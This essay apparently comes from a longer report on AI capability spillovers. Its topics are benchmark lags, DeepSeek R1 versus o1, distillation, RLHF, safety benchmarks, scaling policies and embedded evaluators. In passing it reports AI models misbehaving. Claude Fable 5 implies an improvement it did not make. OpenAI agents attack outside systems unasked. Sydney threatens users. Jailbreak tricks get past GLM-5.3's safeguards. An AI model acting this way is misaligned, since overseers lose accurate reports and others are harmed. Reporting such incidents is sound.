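| AISI | Cybersecurity, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, long tasks | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
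| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Open models | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Open models | 8–10 months |

Raschka and Epoch's cyber team measured different abilities in different models, so their figures don't conflict. A developer can be nearly level with the leaders on general knowledge and well behind on hacking. But the last four rows suggest that followers look closest on the abilities that are easiest to measure. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, on purpose or by accident, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If they do, Epoch's own index understates the gap. Long tasks are also more likely to expose weaknesses that short questions don't.

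The measured gap depends even on which of Artificial Analysis's indices is used. On its main index, which Willison quoted in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On the index that Raschka used, it had only just caught up with Fable 5.1.

All of these estimates leave out models that companies keep private, as Raschka acknowledges. In 2020 DeepMind, the follower, was keeping its work private, so it was closer to OpenAI than it looked. If the leaders now hold back their best models for longer than the followers do, the real gap is wider than the public one. The evidence supports little more precision than a gap of three to seven months, and probably more on hard tasks.

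### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Followers may be close behind because they copy the leaders, or because they were already working toward the same results. Reasoning models are the best case for examining this, since leaders and followers both left an unusually good record.

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning in which it tried an approach, noticed mistakes and started again. It did much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that o1 kept improving with more of this training and when it spent longer reasoning before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method, and users saw only summaries of the reasoning.

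DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with free weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Raschka counts R1 as 130 days behind the frontier, which is the time since the o1 preview came out. But on DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1, released 46 days before R1.

DeepSeek had a head start. It had published the reinforcement-learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1. The method has a model answer the same question many times and marks every answer. Each answer then gets a number:

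advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets four right, earning 1 point for each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Similar methods usually train a second large network to judge how well the first one is doing, and DeepSeek's method saves a lot of computing power by leaving it out.

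*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying this method to a model that had not been shown worked examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model mainly for correct answers. Its success rate on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to write much longer solutions and check its own work without being told to. DeepSeek also listed two approaches that had failed. One scored individual steps of a solution, and the other searched through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one of these, so OpenAI's announcement evidently hadn't revealed the method.

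Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, and had also found that it could do without both approaches. The two companies seem to have reached a similar, simple method independently, but both had already seen o1. They knew from it that long reasoning was worth the extra computation and that reinforcement learning could produce it. Either fact could have saved them months of deciding what to try.

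DeepSeek would probably have built something like R1 eventually, since it was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but o1 probably made it try harder and sooner. A few months' acceleration is a reasonable estimate, but as with GPT-3, it is a guess. Knowledge then flowed the other way, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all read R1's public paper, which described a cheap method and two approaches that had failed.

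### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent of a grid of numbers can't be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications as the grid grows. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

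Spillover from Anthropic's published proof is a poor explanation because OpenAI had almost no time to copy it. Chance alone is not a good one either. If two labs each solved a given problem on a random day of the same year, the probability that they solved it on the same day would be 1 in 365. But across a hundred such problems, the probability of at least one match is about 24%, and AI systems were solving a great many problems in 2026.

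Release dates can also be closer together than discoveries. A lab that has finished a proof may hurry to publish when it hears that a competitor is about to, as the French and American physicists did with their neutron results in 1939. Even so, two labs solved a problem within a short time of each other that people had failed to solve for more than four decades, very likely because both had recently built models that were good enough.

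Parallel discovery and spillovers are hard to treat as rival explanations, because parallel discovery can depend on earlier spillovers. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models partly because they began with the same transformer design and scaling laws, and partly because some of the same people worked at both. Each may have found its proof in November 2026 without help from the other, but both could do so because of knowledge that had spread years earlier.

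### Does it help to know the method?

Epoch AI ran something close to an experiment on how much it helps to know a method, using AI models as the researchers (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test was based on a recent paper about SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models that had never seen the paper a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each, and no internet access.

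Neither model came close to matching SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Epoch lowered that to 15% after accounting for how much slower Sol's method was and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical experiments until one did well by chance. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, though it implied in its write-up that it had.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments went badly. None of the models matched the original paper, including Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the full text.

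Astra was a generally stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol and might have done better even without knowing about SDPO, so comparing the old and new models is a weak test of how much that knowledge helped. The failures are more informative, because Fable 5 had the paper, a working starting point and thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and still could not get the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

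A human team at a frontier lab would presumably do better with the same paper, and one technique is a small sample. But the result fits what happened with Hadoop, which took Yahoo about two years of engineering even with Google's design. As AI models get better at running experiments, followers should be able to put papers to use sooner, and publication will then help them more than it does now.

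### Chips or ideas?

How much followers can gain from other people's ideas depends on what drives progress. If models improve mainly because companies buy more chips, a follower needs money and suppliers, and a leaked method won't help it much. Leaks help followers more if progress depends more on better algorithms.

Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

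Epoch AI's data point the same way:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with just over a quarter of the computation that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, and got a far better model. By these estimates, xAI used 86 times as much computation as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored about the same six months earlier. Epoch labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and Kaplan's remark about outsiders' guesses suggests such figures may be too high. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for computing power alone to explain the scores.

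A company short of chips has a strong reason to develop more efficient algorithms itself, and DeepSeek developed several. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. If he is right, a company with few chips should fall behind on ideas too. When it doesn't, either its researchers are exceptionally good or it is getting some of its ideas from companies that ran the experiments.

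The table counts only the operations that each developer carried out itself. If a developer trains its model partly on the answers of a stronger one, its total leaves out the computation that went into the stronger model, so the developer looks more efficient than it is.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

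DeepSeek's R1 paper measures how much a model can gain from distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek trained two versions of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained with extensive reinforcement learning of its own solved 47% of the problems on a mathematics contest. The version trained on examples produced with R1 solved 72.6%, and R1 itself solved about 80%. For a model of that size, distillation was cheaper and much more effective than learning alone, but the distilled model still did worse than R1.

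In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (Gibney, 2025), but conceded that its web data would have included some AI-written text. DeepSeek also pointed out that it had collected the data for the experiment that used no worked examples by July 2024, before any advanced reasoning model was public. R1 is unlikely to have picked up its reasoning from web pages written before o1 existed, but the underlying model could still have learned other things from ChatGPT's answers.

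Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI published its own report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September.

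These accusations come from companies with something to gain. Anthropic, which has long supported American export controls on chips, argued that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. But a developer probably wouldn't go to so much trouble for worthless data, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that its staff, at least, thought the newest model's answers were useful.

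### Why distillation may matter less than the labs suggest

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a copier learned. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it trained smaller models on R1's output, so 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a modest addition, and many of them may have been useless. Yet a small number of good examples can improve a model substantially. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The model went from solving 8 of the contest's 30 problems to 17, partly because the researchers also made it think for longer.

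Arnav Gudibande and colleagues got a much less impressive result in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first rated the models about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. On tasks that the copied answers didn't cover, the models closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT.

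The difference between the two studies can be explained by the models they started with. The Qwen model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and 1,000 examples taught it to apply it. The weaker models of 2023 had much less knowledge to build on. Distillation therefore seems to help most when the follower already has a strong model and wants a particular skill. It depends on absorptive capacity and can't replace it, so a company that can't train a good model of its own won't get one by training on a few million of Claude's answers.

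Sceptics also argue that distillation keeps copiers behind, because a follower can't learn from a model until it has access to it, and a student trained only to imitate will rarely surpass its teacher. DeepSeek said of its own distillation experiment that going beyond current limits would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The newsletter Interconnects sees a similar pattern in the market, where closed models keep making valuable new tasks possible and open ones are "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

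This is a good argument that distillation won't put a copier in the lead, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. Suppose a follower would be 12 months behind on its own and distillation brings it to within three. It would still be in second place, but it would have every capability nine months sooner. That may reassure people who worry about who will win the race, but not people who worry about how soon a careless company will have a dangerous capability.

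A company can also use a competitor's answers to get through the early stages of training quickly, then continue with its own reinforcement learning. Because that later training rewards correct answers, the ability of the competitor's model doesn't limit the result. Nobody outside these companies knows how often this happens.

### What a three-month lag can prove

A short lag can't prove copying, because nobody knows how far behind the followers would have been on their own, but changes in the lag offer a little evidence. Between 2020 and 2026 the leading labs became much more secretive about their methods. If followers had depended mainly on the leaders' papers, they should have fallen further behind. Instead, the wait for an open equivalent fell from 23 months after GPT-3 to well under a year. Followers must have made up for the missing papers with some mixture of money, chips, hiring,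 distillation and their own research. More recent figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's average lag was three months in late 2025 and four in early 2026, while AISI's shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7.

The gap between Moonshot and Amazon is harder to explain by leaks. Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, hires from the same pool of engineers as the frontier labs, and is a large investor in Anthropic. If knowledge mostly travelled through staff and conversation, Amazon ought to be closer to the frontier than a smaller company in Beijing, yet its best open-weight model is about three months further behind. Distillation could be the reason, since an American company that broke its competitors' terms on a large scale would soon be in court. Moonshot may instead have better researchers, and two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

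The strongest evidence of copying is a copied mistake, as when four developers trained their models on 300 billion tokens because OpenAI had. Finding such mistakes requires details of how the followers trained their models, which index scores don't show and fewer and fewer companies publish.

Whatever its cause, a short lag means that a leader has little time before others can do the same. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted defenders, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks unaided. By September, an Anthropic team reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Z.ai's open-weight model could build such attacks too. In the team's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models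 with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor, but a US government centre had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Defenders had used the five months to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and the same lag would have given them just as much time if Z.ai had worked out everything for itself.

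## Does safety research make rivals' systems more capable, or safer?

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gained the ability to build sophisticated cyberattacks without gaining safeguards as strong as Claude's. Safety research can also spread capabilities without equally strong safeguards, because some of it makes models more useful as well as safer. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to control and to sell.

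### Training on human judgements

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Safety researchers wanted to train AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, worked with Shane Legg and others at DeepMind on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 answers, which the person gave in less than an hour.

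With a language model, developers usually go through four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them.
3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a number *r*.
4. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

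In the third step, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI also uses in its index. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Whenever a person picks B, training lowers A's score a little and raises B's. In the fourth step, developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without it, the language model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

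OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and described the result, InstructGPT, in March 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. RLHF also made the model more obedient, so whether it was safer depended on what users asked for. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when they asked it to be toxic.

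That November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way, starting from a newer model. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

### Did the inventors of RLHF speed up AI?

In early 2023, after leaving OpenAI, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good.

He argued that researchers need to solve the simple version of a problem before they can make progress on harder versions. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. RLHF showed that it was practical, and safety researchers needed the same tools for more ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems help people judge work too complicated to check alone. He accepted that RLHF can teach a model to give answers that merely look good, but thought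 researchers would learn more about that problem by building such systems than by speculating about them.

Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought that imitating good answers, the first of the four steps, worked nearly as well as all four for commercial purposes, and that somebody would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought holding back would have had a downside, because if nobody had made models useful, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when companies finally noticed.

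Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He also argued that people had been underestimating language models, and that some other product would soon have corrected them.

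Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to 16. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave RLHF much less credit. These are guesses about the whole field, and a particular rival could have gained much more time.

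Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone else would have done the work on RLHF. Habryka said that the only other lab focused on capabilities with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. DeepMind also had one for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead that project, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before he moved to DeepMind. So the three labs that had RLHF working by 2022 all got it partly from the same small group of people. If RLHF had been obvious and valuable, at least one well-funded company would probably have developed it independently in the two and a half years after GPT-3. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have done RLHF or something equally good without him.

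In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The independent writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that companies couldn't sell a chatbot without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training data, because earlier models without RLHF lacked some of Sydney's faults. An outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained one chatbot can't settle the question.

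Habryka seems right that RLHF mattered commercially. The InstructGPT results suggest that it was more than a minor improvement, at least to the people rating the answers. But it may be more important that safety researchers helped to train large language models at all, which Christiano conceded was the best argument that they had done harm. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws probably helped rivals more than RLHF did.

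### From induction heads to H3

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Their work looks less commercially useful than RLHF, because understanding a model doesn't by itself make it better at anything.

In March 2022 Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a small part of a transformer that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley" once, an induction head will help the model complete the next "Mr". Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training, at the same time as models get much better at using earlier text to make predictions.

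Nine months later Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which introduced a design called H3. They wanted to improve state-space models, which were worse than transformers at language. These models process text by updating a running summary, so they need less computation than transformers on very long documents. To find out why they were worse at language, the researchers used a simple test, based on Anthropic's work, in which a model has to recall what followed a particular symbol earlier in a sequence. Transformers were right every time, but one existing state-space model was right only about a third of the time. The researchers then designed H3 to do this kind of recall, and it also got a perfect score. On ordinary text, H3 came close to a transformer of the same size, and a version that kept two of the transformer's attention layers did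 slightly better than the transformer.

Dao and Albert Gu used a similar test a year later for their Mamba design, which AI21 Labs built into a commercial model, Jamba, in March 2024. So an interpretability finding from a safety-focused lab helped outsiders design new models, and the link is easy to trace through citations. Anthropic contributed a way to diagnose a weakness, not the design itself. Fu and his colleagues also used an older memory test that required much the same skill, and they might have found the weakness with that alone, so Anthropic's finding probably sped up this work only slightly.

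### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how often safety work and capability overlap, which a few examples can't show. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each model they calculated a single capability score, which is a weighted average of its results:

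capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Each *z* is the model's result on one test, rescaled so that tests with different units are comparable. The researchers used a standard statistical method to choose the weights *w* so that the average captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about three quarters. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% that the rankings are unrelated, and −100% that the order is reversed.

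The correlation with general capability was around 80% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Ratings of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, which many people treated as a measure of alignment, also rose with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models did worse on safety, with a correlation of nearly −90%. Other tests, including some for bias and for whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, showed little correlation with general capability.

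A high correlation doesn't show that research on TruthfulQA made anyone's models more capable. Bigger models know more facts, so they would have scored better even if nobody had worked on truthfulness. The study is better evidence that some safety progress would have happened anyway, and that a lab citing such scores may be taking credit for gains that came from scale. Correlations between existing models also can't predict the effect of a new technique, which might improve safety without changing capability. But the results suggest that a lab worried about helping its rivals should work on the safety problems that don't get better as models grow.

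Ren and others followed this rule in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Unlike TruthfulQA, this method separates lying from ignorance. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty.

### The race to the top

If rivals adopt a careful lab's safety practices, the benefit may outweigh the harm from capabilities that leak to them. Amodei calls this spread of safety practices the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee the industry better after seeing detailed analyses of the risks. He also expects good practices to attract talented people, so that competitors have to match those practices.

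Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He thinks a company that isn't in the lead can also influence others in these ways, though less strongly. This matters because leading also speeds up the field.

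Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happened. But according to estimates, OpenAI and DeepMind staff were far more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic staff were to leave for either company, which suggests that rivals had a reason to care what candidates thought.

There is better evidence that techniques spread. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a variant of RLHF in which a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human ones. Two years later DeepSeek reported that it had used the approach for its V3 model, and emphasised that V3 did much better on subjective evaluations of quality. DeepSeek still got an F overall from the Future of Life Institute, so Anthropic's technique had reached one of the least careful labs, which valued it as a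 way to make a better product.

A dispute in early 2026 tested the theory with customers. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so the public rewarded the refusal. But hours after the department acted, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. A large customer that dislikes a safety practice can push rivals away from it, even when recruits and app users push them towards it.

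### Responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. A company with such a policy tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and decides in advance which safeguards each level of danger will require. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

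OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish their own by February 2025. They included Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with such a policy, but Mistral and Z.ai were not among them.

Anthropic went first, but it wasn't the only influence. METR, under an earlier name, had developed the idea and was promoting it to several labs. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI announced in October that it was writing such a policy. Recruits may have played a part, but their influence isn't needed to explain why companies signed a promise at a government summit.

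Some rivals copied the practice as well as the written policy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, also because of biological risks. xAI published a draft policy in February 2025, but it released Grok 4 that July without safety results, which it published the following month. OpenAI already had a team that could run the tests and build the safeguards. Rivals need absorptive capacity to use safety research, just as they do to use capabilities research, and the least careful labs are likely to have the least of it.

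The escape clauses spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the pledge that had started the trend. According to Axios, Anthropic now promises to delay dangerous models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

That condition greatly weakens the promise. Suppose three labs are within a few weeks of one another and each adopts Anthropic's wording. None has a significant lead, so none has promised to wait, even if all three think their next model could be catastrophic. Although one could argue that a pause by a single lab wouldn't help much because the others would carry on, the original pledge was supposed to put pressure on them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that companies could have avoided the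 problem by pushing for laws that made their voluntary commitments binding.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The latest practice to spread is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They can watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its promises. Evaluators who see only a finished model can't do most of this.

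In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require them elsewhere. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". By 18 September the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for embedding too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers, welcomed these calls.

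The companies had reasons to act besides a race to the top, although their announcements came quickly enough to look like one. Shortly before, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's promise to the alarm over that incident as well as to Anthropic's plan. Anthropic also did not start every such effort. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces those talks to an essay that Demis Hassabis published in July.

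On 29 September President Trump and the heads or founders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

- controls on models during training and use
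- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

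The accord brought in Meta and xAI, which the Future of Life Institute grades well below Anthropic. It also weakened the practice. Its clause on outside scrutiny, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't mention evaluators working inside the company or having an employee's access. A company could comply by hiring an accounting firm to read its documents. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Mistral.

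Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest in practice:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR's team | Different for each group, depending on its task |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

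According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six people to Anthropic, and the company can't veto their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

OpenAI therefore copied more than the document. It gives its evaluators unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to hand over. But the evaluators have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts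 Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the promise. The accord had set a weaker common standard, which was easier for OpenAI to meet than the promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

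Anthropic's own evaluation partnership with Accenture is open to criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. But Accenture had agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, and it sells AI services to other businesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators.

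The other signatories have done less so far. In early December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). It is too early to tell whether Meta and xAI will give their auditors access comparable to METR's.

### What labs will and won't share

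Labs may have better reasons to share safety findings than capability findings. If Claude can solve a customer's problem and ChatGPT can't, the customer will notice and switch, so Anthropic gains from keeping its methods secret. Safety is harder to compete on, because serious failures are rarer and a company can't easily prove that its own model would have behaved better. Each lab also gains when its rivals are safer, because a customer whose chatbot tries to blackmail someone may give up on AI altogether instead of switching, and a large enough disaster could kill everyone.

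The same reasoning predicts that labs will spend too little on safety, because a lab pays the full cost of its safety research while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Competitors also gained from Bell Labs' research, but Bell could at least charge them for a licence.

Labs sometimes behave as the argument predicts. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. It is hard to imagine them sharing their training methods in the same way. But the argument applies only to safety problems that customers can't easily see. People notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and they can switch to a competitor's in seconds. A lab that learns to block dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones therefore has a commercial advantage and a reason to keep its method secret.

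Some of the most important safety evidence is also valuable to competitors. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because AI that improves itself could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

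If that was the real aim, Anthropic was showing the restraint that people worried about spillovers want. The redactions also protected its commercial position and made METR's reasoning harder for the public to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents embedded evaluators as a way round the problem, since they can see what the company won't publish and report their conclusions. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can carry better ways of testing models from one to the other. It will also know confidential information about both, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for evaluators.

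## In theory, does sharing knowledge make a technology race faster or more dangerous?

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report make sense as a safety measure if shared knowledge speeds up a race, and if a faster or closer race is more dangerous. Mathematical models of these two ideas give conflicting results. In one model, competitors usually take more risks when they know more about one another. In another, from November 2026, labs that publish everything almost stop racing.

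### Teams that know where they stand

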